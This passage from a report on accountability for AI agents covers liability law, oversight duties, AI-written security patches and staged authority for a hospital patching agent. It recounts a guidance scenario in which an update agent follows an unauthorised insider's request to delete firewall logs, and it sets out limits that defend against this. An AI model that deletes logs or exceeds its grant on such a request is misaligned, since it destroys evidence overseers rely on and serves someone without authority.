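The legislature spelled this out after industry objected. The trade group TechNet feared that the bill would create strict liability, which holds a defendant liable even if it was not careless. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also worried that courts would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records an amendment of 2 September that clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

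The barred defence may still be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted by itself but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and a lawyer could often present the same facts either way. The Assembly committee also asked whether owners of rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside its duties, as employers sometimes claim about employees.

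A written grant of authority could help either side in such a case. If the warehouse had enforced a rule against the agent restarting cooling equipment, that would be evidence that it had taken care. If it had written the rule down but left the agent able to restart the controller, the caterer could use the document to show that the warehouse had foreseen the danger.

### Europe's new product liability rules

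The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are strictly liable, so the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

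Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the warehouse were in Rotterdam and also held a private collector's wine worth €30,000, the collector could claim for the wine, but the caterer could not claim for the food. A business like SaaStr or PocketOS could not claim for deleted business records either, and would have to rely on its contracts or other national law.

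The division of liability for the wine would depend on what each company did:

| Situation | Who may be liable to the collector |
|---|---|
| The vendor's agent was defective and the warehouse used it as intended | The vendor, under the Directive |
| The agent worked properly but the warehouse used it carelessly | The warehouse, under national contract or negligence law |
| The agent was defective and the warehouse was also careless | Both. The vendor's liability to the collector is not reduced. |
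| The warehouse substantially modified the agent and made it defective | The warehouse, which the Directive then treats as a manufacturer |
| The warehouse built a defective agent for its own use | The warehouse, as the manufacturer |

If both companies are at fault, a court could order the vendor to pay the full €30,000, and the vendor could then try to recover a share from the warehouse under national law. The vendor's contract cannot limit what it owes the collector under the Directive, but it may limit what it owes the warehouse. A warehouse that accepts a low cap may therefore have to cover most of the caterer's loss itself.

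It may be hard to tell when a customer has substantially modified an agent. Where no more specific safety rules apply, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. Connecting an agent sold for office computers to cooling equipment, and rewriting its instructions to match, could arguably qualify. Courts have yet to decide such a case.

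The Directive also makes technical cases easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. The recitals, which explain the law's reasoning, extend the presumption of a defect to products without the logging that the law requires, so good records protect the vendor as well as the people its product might harm.

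Under the same recitals, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. This closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap for injuries and damaged property. The executive who missed his meeting because of the adaptive lift would still get nothing, because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

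An agent on the market before 9 December generally stays under the old rules. But a substantial software update counts as a new product, so a vendor that replaces the underlying model in 2027 may bring the agent under the new rules. Claimants also depend on national governments, which have until the same date to put the Directive into their own law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

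### Duties that apply before anyone is harmed

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a victim has to sue to enforce it. Other measures require, or at least recommend, oversight before harm occurs.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Systems that people can understand, override and stop | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher |
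| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using those systems | Human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority | Same dates | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | An independent audit every year | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal oversight, outside audits and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

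Article 26 comes closest to requiring an accountable owner, because it requires overseers to have authority, which lets them do more than watch. The organisation must also support its overseers and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that awareness alone will not achieve much.

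The two articles will not apply to most of the agents discussed so far. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety equipment in critical infrastructure, so an invoice agent falls outside it. A patching agent at a power company probably falls outside it too, because a recital to the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table. An organisation that waits until then to choose overseers would leave its agents without overseers for more than a year.

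The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers rather than to the companies that use their models. It requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on its findings. It must assess whether the developer has designated senior people to carry out its safety rules and given them the power to do so. Any organisation could apply the same test to its accountable owners.

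According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before audits begin, and only the state can enforce it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified, because the definition mostly requires death, injury or a link to catastrophic risk.

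CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* describes the White House accord as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The accord already calls for the kind of outside audit that Illinois will not require until 2028, but a company that skips the audit breaks no law. In Bovens's terms, the accord gives the companies something to explain but does not create a forum that can penalise them.

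Congress could also override the Illinois audits before the first one happens. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include outside auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand. The bill would preserve generally applicable law and rules for users of AI, so an ordinary negligence claim like the caterer's should survive with or without that change.

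### Naming a manager before something goes wrong

Britain's financial regulators already have a system for identifying who answers for a failure. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a statement of the parts of the business they answer for, and the regulator holds a copy. Larger firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together, so that every area has a responsible manager. In the United States, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke requires a certificate from the chief executive, but the certificate doesn't show which manager was responsible for the order router.

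A senior manager is not automatically to blame for everything in the statement. To penalise a manager under the main test, the regulator must prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

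TSB's failed computer migration shows how regulators judge whether an executive took reasonable steps. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers lost access to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main technology supplier properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without testing them enough.

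A bank could face a similar inquiry over a patching agent. Suppose the agent restarts the payment servers at noon on a Friday and customers cannot pay for anything for six hours. The regulators require banks to set a limit on how long an important service can be down and to stay within it, so an outage is not necessarily a breach. If this bank's limit was four hours, the regulators would look for the manager whose statement covered the payment systems.

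The manager's defence would depend on decisions made before that Friday. She would have a good case if she had limited how many servers the agent could restart at once, tested the stop mechanism and followed up earlier alerts, and the outage came from a fault that none of this could have revealed. Her case would be poor if she had accepted the vendor's word that the agent was safe, or had known that it could restart every server at once and left it that way. She could not account for her own conduct by saying that the agent made the decision or that the vendor runs it.

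The regime also makes it harder to blame a junior employee, because only senior people hold these positions. The technician who started the agent that morning would not have a statement of responsibilities. If the bank's technology department could widen the agent's access without telling the manager, responsibility for that decision should be in someone else's statement.

Fines on individuals under the regime have been rare, and managers have an incentive to collect paperwork proving they took reasonable steps. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed reducing the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. A company outside finance could adopt the most useful parts without a regulator. It could have each agent's accountable owner agree in writing to what they answer for, and decide in advance who, if an agent causes harm, will ask what steps its owner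 took.

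## AI systems that write software patches

A software's maker usually writes the patch and decides whether it is fit to release, and each organisation using the software decides whether and when to install it. An AI agent can help with either job, but the two jobs need different authority and different accountable owners.

An agent that writes patches needs to read the source code, run the program in isolation and propose changes, but it does not need access to customers' machines. An agent that installs patches needs administrative control of those machines but does not need permission to alter the source code. The software maker's head of engineering might own the first agent, and the customer's head of IT operations the second. A bad installation harms one organisation, but a bad patch can harm everyone who uses the software. CrowdStrike both wrote its faulty update and installed it on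 customers' machines, so customers had no chance to refuse it.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often reaches its users through a distributor such as Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, fix the current version. The distributor then backports the fix, adapting it to the older versions its customers run.

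### How automated repair works

Suppose a company's supplier website uses this Python function to open an invoice by name:

```python
def read_invoice(name):
    return open("/data/invoices/" + name).read()
```

A request for "march.txt" returns the March invoice. But two dots in a file path mean the folder above, so a request for "../payroll.txt" returns the company's payroll file. A repair system would deal with this in five steps:

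1. It reproduces the flaw by requesting "../payroll.txt" and confirming that the payroll file comes back. Researchers call an input like this a proof of vulnerability.
2. It locates the cause, which is that the function never checks where the combined path leads.
3. It proposes a change to the code.
4. It rebuilds the program and repeats the attack, which should now fail.
5. It runs the program's existing tests to check that ordinary invoices still open.

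*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind, explores several possible causes in parallel before writing a patch, then tests the patch in isolation. In Canonical's system, Surge, several AI models each write a competing backport, and a separate panel of models judges them.

### A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

A system might propose this change to the invoice function, which deletes every "../" from the requested name:

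```python
def read_invoice(name):
    name = name.replace("../", "")
    return open("/data/invoices/" + name).read()
```

| Request | What the patched function looks for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| march.txt | The March invoice | The existing test passes |
| ../payroll.txt | A file called payroll.txt among the invoices, which does not exist | The known attack fails, as it should |
| ....//payroll.txt | ../payroll.txt, the real payroll file | The attack works, and no test covers it |

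In the last row, deleting the "../" in the middle leaves characters that form another "../". The patch stops the reported attack but does not fix the cause. A better patch would work out the full path and refuse anything outside the invoice folder.

A patch can also fail by blocking too much. Refusing every name that contains two consecutive dots would stop both attacks, but it would also reject "smith..march.txt", a name a supplier may have used for years. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), which covers a study by the security vendor Tuskira, warns that a stricter check can reject input that used to work, and that a fix to how a program handles memory can change the program's timing.

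Having several models judge a patch should catch some of these errors, but they may all miss the same kinds of errors. In Anthropic's test of command approval, people and the automated reviewer missed many of the same dangerous commands.

The headline figures for these systems do not measure how often a patch passes its tests but later proves wrong. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes in six months. Even if all 72 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* adds that people oversaw those fixes, so the rate for unreviewed patches could be higher.

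### DARPA's competition

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was an early public test of automated repair. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind. Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025.

The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what the systems ought to find. Some tasks covered a whole program and others a recent change to one. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not touch their systems once they had installed them on the competition's servers. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the combined results:

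| Measure | All teams combined |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (61%) |
| Real flaws found, which nobody had planted | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Spending on computing and AI models | $359,000 |
| Cost per successful task | About $152 |

Elsewhere, DARPA gives higher rates, saying the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The higher rates are consistent with a total of 63 planted flaws instead of 70. With either total, the systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found.

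The $152 is the cost per successful task, not per patch. A successful task could also be a proof that a flaw existed or an assessment of someone else's report, and several teams could succeed at the same task. Dividing the total cost by the 43 planted flaws that were patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, which includes the cost of finding them.

The systems did worse on real flaws in C, a language in which memory errors are common. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that six of the 18 real flaws were in C and 12 in Java. All 11 patches were for Java.

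DARPA's organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, but the totals they presented do not show how many patches passed the automated tests and then failed the manual check. The teams used models from mid-2025, so newer systems probably do better. DARPA paid the finalists to keep looking for flaws in important software after the competition, and they had found 83 by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

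### Flaws found, fixes accepted and fixes installed

Google has connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that feeds open-source programs unusual inputs until they crash. Since July 2026, enrolled projects have been able to receive a proposed patch with a report of a memory error in C or C++ code.

OpenAI's security agent Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. In 30 days of testing, it scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings (The Hacker News, 2026).

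Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects, last updated on 2 November.

| Programme | Flaws found | Fixes accepted | Fixes installed by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender | OSS-Fuzz now supplies them | 72 by October 2025 | Unknown |
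| Codex Security | 11,353 critical or high-severity findings in 30 days | Not counted in the March figures | Unknown |
| Project Glasswing | 37,966 possible flaws, of which Anthropic reported 5,087 to maintainers | 629 | Unknown |

The programmes count different things, so the rows are not a ranking. Glasswing's 629 includes any patch that a project released after receiving a report, whether or not an AI wrote it.

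Projects have patched a larger share of the flaws reported through Glasswing, but the backlog has grown. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and projects had patched 97, or 6%, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. By November, projects had patched 12%, but the number still unpatched had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and projects patched about three. At that rate of patching, the backlog would take nearly four years to clear, even if no new reports arrived. The actual time is probably shorter, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and some will prove to be false alarms.

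Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who has audited the project since it began, finds fewer repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Timing may account for some of the gap, since the ledger omits details until a disclosure period ends, but Anthropic had not explained it when the article came out.

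Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair the code they maintain. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to agree.

The three programmes' totals don't measure how many users are protected. Anthropic warns that a patch it counts may not have been widely installed. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and an installed fix. A single flaw in the image-processing program ImageMagick can affect 18 or more packages that include the program, and each package needs an update. Organisations also have more fixes to install. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) puts Microsoft's November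 release at nearly 1,100 fixes, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025.

### What maintainers say

Maintainers disagree about the quality of machine-written reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software protects much of the internet, called reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit that an engineer could check at once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes him in its account of OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to projects without human review.

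Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. Anthropic sent his project 45 reports in early November. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and another six were real but minor. Professional testers who checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner had rejected only one as invalid.

Both results can be right. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, across 48 projects, while Stenberg judged a batch for one heavily examined program. He also knows what curl is supposed to protect against, and Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions. Maintainers also rate fewer findings as severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or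 critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Even good reports are a burden in large numbers. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The curl project changed its rules in October so that people must report minor flaws openly, as ordinary bugs, instead of through the private process for serious ones (Stenberg, 2026).

Attaching a patch to each report helps only if enough of the patches are usable. If a maintainer takes four hours to write a fix and one hour to review a machine-written one, a usable patch saves three hours and an unusable one wastes an hour, so reviewing saves time overall only when more than a quarter of the patches are usable. This assumes the reported flaws are real. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-generated patches take projects more effort to review than they are worth, and Google sends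 none to projects that restrict AI-written code.

### Who approves a patch

| Programme | Who approves the patch |
|---|---|
| CodeMender through OSS-Fuzz | A Google engineer while the service is in beta, then the project's maintainers |
| Codex Security | Presumably the developers whose code it scans |
| Project Glasswing | The project's maintainers |
| Claude Security | A person at the customer |
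| Ubuntu's regular updates | Ubuntu's engineers |
| Ubuntu's Edge archive | AI judges and automated tests, with engineers taking the difficult cases |

Google describes its engineers' review of CodeMender patches as temporary, so maintainers may later be the first people to see a patch. The technology site TNW (2026) reports that a person must approve every patch from Claude Security before anyone applies it.

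The Edge archive comes closest to release without human review. On 12 November 2026 Canonical began offering Surge's patches there before its engineers had finished checking them. The archive is optional and open to customers of Ubuntu Pro, Canonical's security subscription. Ubuntu's *New Edge archive offers opt-in AI-driven security remediation and backports* says people will still validate everything in the regular updates.

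Canonical says it ships AI-written patches because some customers are unwilling to stay exposed for as long as human review and long testing take. It had already raised its output from about 1,400 fixes a quarter in early 2025 to about 3,100 by mid-2026, according to It's FOSS's *Canonical is Now Shipping AI-Written Security Patches to Ubuntu Pro Users* (2026), and it expects far more flaws in 2027. But according to Help Net Security's *Ubuntu AI security patches are here* (2026), customers who turn on Edge must also decide whether each patch is safe for production, a decision normally settled by Ubuntu's own testing. They therefore need someone responsible for that decision as well as for installation.

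### Which patches could go out unreviewed

The evidence supports unreviewed release only as an optional preview, for customers who can test a patch before relying on it. Backports to ordinary programs are the best candidates. Surge starts from a fix that already exists for the current version, so the AI only has to adapt it. Running the original attack and the program's tests gives some check on the result, although the older code may contain a second route to the flaw that the newer code does not.

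A memory error that reliably crashes a program is also a reasonable candidate for an AI-written patch, because an automated test can check whether the crash still happens. Code that checks passwords or permissions is a poor candidate, because a program with a faulty patch may keep working normally for legitimate users while also letting an intruder in. Canonical excludes the kernel from Surge because the kernel needs a different method of backporting.

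Nothing published so far justifies sending unreviewed patches to everyone automatically. CodeMender's 72 accepted fixes do not rule out an error rate of 4%. At that rate, a distributor releasing 3,100 fixes a quarter would send out about 124 bad ones, and at 1% it would still send out 31.

Canonical's engineers must validate Surge's patches before moving them from Edge into the regular updates, so Canonical could soon provide better evidence by publishing how many they reject or correct. If they checked 300 patches thoroughly and found no errors, the error rate for that kind of patch would probably be below 1%.

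## A worked example: giving a patching agent authority in stages

The six-agency guidance from ASD's ACSC describes an update agent that installs patches on a company's devices. The company has given it broad write access to the devices' files for this purpose. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch everywhere and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group, and the company loses records that might have shown what the insider was doing.

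The same guidance recommends several limits that bear on this request.

| Limit | Effect on the insider's request | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check who is asking | The system refuses the whole request | Someone in the IT group, or using a stolen IT account, would pass |
| Give the agent no write access to logs | The patch goes on, but the deletion fails | Administrator rights on a machine usually include power over its own logs |
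| Hold log deletions for a person | The deletion waits for review | A tired reviewer may approve it |
| Issue credentials only when a task needs them | None, if the credential for patching also permits deletion | Ten minutes is long enough to delete a log |

Removing write access to logs is the most dependable of these, because it works no matter who asks. It is difficult with a patching agent, since installing software usually takes administrator rights, which would also let the agent alter logs. The company can instead keep those rights in a conventional patching tool and let the agent ask the tool only to install a given patch on a given group of machines. The tool has no command for deleting logs. It must also check the software maker's digital signature on each patch, or an attacker could disguise a log-wiping script as an update. Each machine can also copy its logs to a server that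 neither the agent nor the tool can alter.

### Four levels of authority

Suppose a private hospital group has 10,000 computers: 9,000 staff computers, 900 internal servers and 100 internet-facing servers. It has chosen to follow CISA's three-day deadline for the most urgent flaws. It also has 300 medical devices, such as infusion pumps, which the agent is not allowed to touch. The organisation and its limits are illustrative.

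The agent can hold one of four levels of authority:

1. Recommend: it matches new flaws to the group's machines, works out the deadlines and ranks the work.
2. Prepare: it also tests patches on spare machines and drafts requests for approval, including instructions for removing the patch.
3. Install on a small reversible group: it can have a patch installed on up to 100 staff computers.
4. Install everywhere within limits: it can run a staged release across all 10,000 computers.

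| | 1. Recommend | 2. Prepare | 3. Small group | 4. Everywhere within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner, by name | Patching manager | Patching manager | Head of staff computing | Head of IT operations |
| Credentials | Read-only access to the inventory and flaw notices | The same, plus control of 20 test machines | Permission to request one patch for one group, lasting four hours | A new permission for each stage of a release |
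| Limits | Changes nothing and reports only to the patching team | Cannot reach any machine in use | 100 staff computers at a time, and only patches that came off cleanly in tests | Approved patches only, in four stages. No access to medical devices, logs, backups or account settings. |
| Log | Sources and reasons for each ranking | Test results and drafts as well | The patching tool's record of every request, refusal and result | The same, plus approvals and health checks |
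| Stop mechanism | Disable the agent's account | The same, then wipe the test machines | An on-call technician pauses the tool and cancels the permission | The same, plus an automatic pause after a failed health check |
| Promotion | Agrees with staff on 300 flaws and misses none with a three-day deadline | 30 patches in a row install and uninstall as the agent said they would | 300 independent installations without harm, and no breach in tests with malicious requests | None. The grant ends each quarter unless the owner renews it. |
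| Demotion | Misses a three-day flaw. Staff rank by hand until they know why. | Reports a test result that the machine's own log contradicts. Back to 1. | Tries to exceed a limit, or harms a machine without reporting it. Back to 2. | The same faults, a failed rollback, or a new model or tool. Back to 3. |

The owner changes because an owner needs control over the machines at risk. The patching manager can stop a bad recommendation but probably can't decide when a hospital's servers restart.

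The owner of the next level decides whether to promote the agent, but demotion should happen automatically. ASD's ACSC recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. If the agent tries to use the tool to patch an infusion pump, the tool blocks the request and cancels the agent's permission to install anything, and staff investigate afterwards. The agent will sometimes lose its authority for a day over an innocent mistake, which matters little if staff can run the tool themselves.

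The stop mechanism has to block new installations but let those under way finish, because interrupting one can leave a machine unable to start. Staff should test it during a real release, since stopping an idle agent doesn't show whether the mechanism handles installations in progress correctly.

Many organisations could stay at level 2 and let an ordinary patching tool carry out each approved release. Level 4 becomes useful when, say, a patch fails on 300 machines for a dozen different reasons and the team can't sort through the failures in time. Even then, the agent can only retry the installation or refer the machine to a technician.

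### Standing approval and the night shift

NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* argues that organisations cannot assess every new flaw from scratch and should settle most of their response beforehand. It advises them to sort machines with similar needs into maintenance groups. Each group then has a plan for routine patches, for emergencies, for flaws that have no patch yet and for machines that nobody can patch. The hospital can base its standing approval on the emergency plan for staff computers:

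> The agent may release a patch to staff computers without a separate decision if the software's maker has signed it, it fixes a flaw with a three-day deadline, and it has installed and uninstalled cleanly on our test machines. The release must follow the four stages. This approval does not cover servers or medical devices. It ends on 31 March, and the head of IT operations answers for it.

Servers still need a person's decision, so a duty manager approves each patch once for every server named in the request.

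Suppose a patch for the appointment website is ready at 2 a.m., and installing it will take the site down for 15 minutes. The agent is not authorised to accept that outage, and the on-call technician should not have to guess whether it is acceptable. The head of the appointment service can decide in advance that the site may be down for up to 30 minutes between 1 and 5 a.m. Within that limit, the technician can install the approved patch. For a longer outage, the technician phones the duty manager, whom the head of the service has authorised to decide.

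The plan also needs a default for when nobody answers. After trying the duty manager and a deputy for 20 minutes, the technician could disconnect the appointment site, because patients can book by phone. Disconnecting medication records might do more harm than the flaw, so the technician could keep that system running, restrict which computers can reach it and continue calling.

NIST observes that organisations tend to see outages from patching as self-inflicted and outages from cyberattacks as somebody else's doing. A duty manager who expects to be blamed only for patching outages will be tempted to refuse every risky patch. The hospital should therefore make the manager record a reason for refusing a patch as well as for approving one.

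### A release in 72 hours

The hospital's clock starts when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog. The schedule below assumes that the flaw affects all 10,000 computers.

| Hours | Work | Computers patched by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The agent lists affected machines and tests the patch. Staff copy evidence from servers that need a check for compromise. The duty manager approves the patch for servers. | 0 |
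| 6 to 12 | First 1%: 85 staff computers, 10 internal servers and 5 internet-facing servers | 100 |
| 12 to 24 | Up to 10%, including the other 95 internet-facing servers | 1,000 |
| 24 to 48 | Up to 50% | 5,000 |
| 48 to 60 | Up to 100% | 10,000 |
| 60 to 72 | Technicians deal with failures and block any unpatched computer from the network | 10,000, less any blocked |

All internet-facing servers are patched within 24 hours, in line with the CISA timetable that Inside Privacy describes. Until then, staff should switch off the vulnerable feature or restrict access to it where they can, and set a date for removing the restriction.

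CISA's directive is vague about what a check for compromise involves. IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) predicts that it will mostly involve searching logs and similar records for known signs of an attack. The agent could help with the search, but it should work from copies of the records.

Six hours is a short trial for a patch. For emergencies, NIST suggests trying a patch on a few machines for minutes to hours, then installing it on the rest over the following hours or days. A larger first group would represent the whole hospital better, but a bad patch would also damage more machines. In New Relic's *Canary Deploys Best Practices*, a Google engineer describes the choice as a balance between group size, trial length and what the team measures.

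The timing of the observation period matters as well as its length. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that some faults appear only under real traffic, even when releases are fully automated. If the first group consists of office computers and the patch is installed at midnight, six hours without a problem show little more than that the computers can start. The group should include computers on wards where people are working.

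A health check needs a comparison group, because some computers fail every day. *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) describes a Google system that compares servers that have received a change with similar servers that have not. The system does not try to establish whether either group is healthy in absolute terms.

For comparison, the hospital could restart 100 similar computers without the patch. The release can continue if four patched computers and three unpatched ones fail to come back within 30 minutes, but it should stop if 15 patched computers and three unpatched ones fail.

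Adding checks can increase false alarms. If 20 independent checks each give a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will go off in about 64% of harmless releases. In *You're already running canary servers*, Keleher finds many measurements too noisy for automatic decisions and prefers concrete tests, such as a set number of successful requests. The hospital could require that every computer restarts, staff can log in, and each patched server completes 500 ordinary transactions.

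The patching tool should run these checks and start the rollback itself, so neither depends on the agent's account of its own work. When a check fails, the tool stops new installations and removes the patch from the machines that failed. It leaves the patch on healthy machines, because removing it would expose them again. A technician should decide whether to roll back a database, since restoring an earlier copy could erase records staff have entered since the patch. A machine that no longer starts cannot uninstall anything, as CrowdStrike's customers discovered, so technicians also need a tested way to repair such machines from outside.

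The number of machines a bad patch damages depends on when the checks catch it. These are the average numbers for three kinds of fault, before any rollback:

| Release stops after | Fault breaks every machine | Fault breaks 1 in 50 | Fault breaks 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |

If 20 technicians each repair one machine an hour, 100 broken machines take five hours and 10,000 take about three weeks of round-the-clock work. Patching a first group of 100 will almost certainly reveal a fault that breaks every machine. The group has an 87% chance of including at least one machine broken by a fault that affects 1 in 50, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects 1 in 500. Staff may also mistake a single broken machine for an unrelated failure.

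Companies that release their own software in stages report good results. The navigation app Waze estimates that this practice can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports significant improvements in reliability at the food company CloudKitchens, where more than 80% of service releases, and more than 95% of those on the critical path, go out in stages. These are the companies' own accounts of ordinary software releases, so they support the staged schedule but provide little evidence about giving an agent control of it.

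### When waiting is worth it

A longer trial gives the hospital more time to discover a faulty patch and gives attackers more time to use the flaw. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advise patching once the expected cost of doing so is no higher than the expected cost of leaving the flaw open. For a choice between installing now and waiting a fixed time, a simplified version is to install now if:

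**chance of exploitation during the delay × breach loss > chance that the delay catches a faulty patch × outage loss avoided**

The calculation leaves out the labour of installing the patch because the hospital pays for it either way. The chance that a delay catches a faulty patch is the share of patches that are faulty multiplied by the share of those that the delay reveals. If 2% are faulty and a two-day wait reveals half of those, the chance is 1%.

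All the figures in this table are invented. The device is a controller for infusion pumps on an isolated network.

| Two-day delay | Internet-facing server | Hospital device |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exploitation during the delay | 3% | 0.01% |
| Breach loss | $2 million | $5 million |
| Expected breach loss from waiting | $60,000 | $500 |
| Chance that the delay catches a faulty patch | 1% | 2% |
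| Outage loss avoided | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Expected outage loss avoided by waiting | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Decision | Install now | Wait |

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so it helps to work out where the decision would change. For the server, installing now is better whenever the chance of exploitation exceeds 0.05%, or one in 2,000, so the 3% estimate could be far too high without changing the decision. For the device, the threshold is 0.4%. If an intruder got into the hospital's network and the chance rose to 1%, the expected breach loss would be $50,000 and installing now would be better than waiting.

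The formula can mislead if the hospital applies it to each server separately, because a faulty patch could bring down all 100 internet-facing servers together. Suppose such an outage would cost $3 million and a six-hour trial on five servers has a 1% chance of preventing it. The trial then saves $30,000 on average. If attackers have a 0.5% chance of breaking in during those six hours, the expected breach loss is $10,000, so the short trial is worthwhile. A two-day trial would catch only a few more faults, but the chance of a break-in might rise to 4%, for an expected loss of $80,000.

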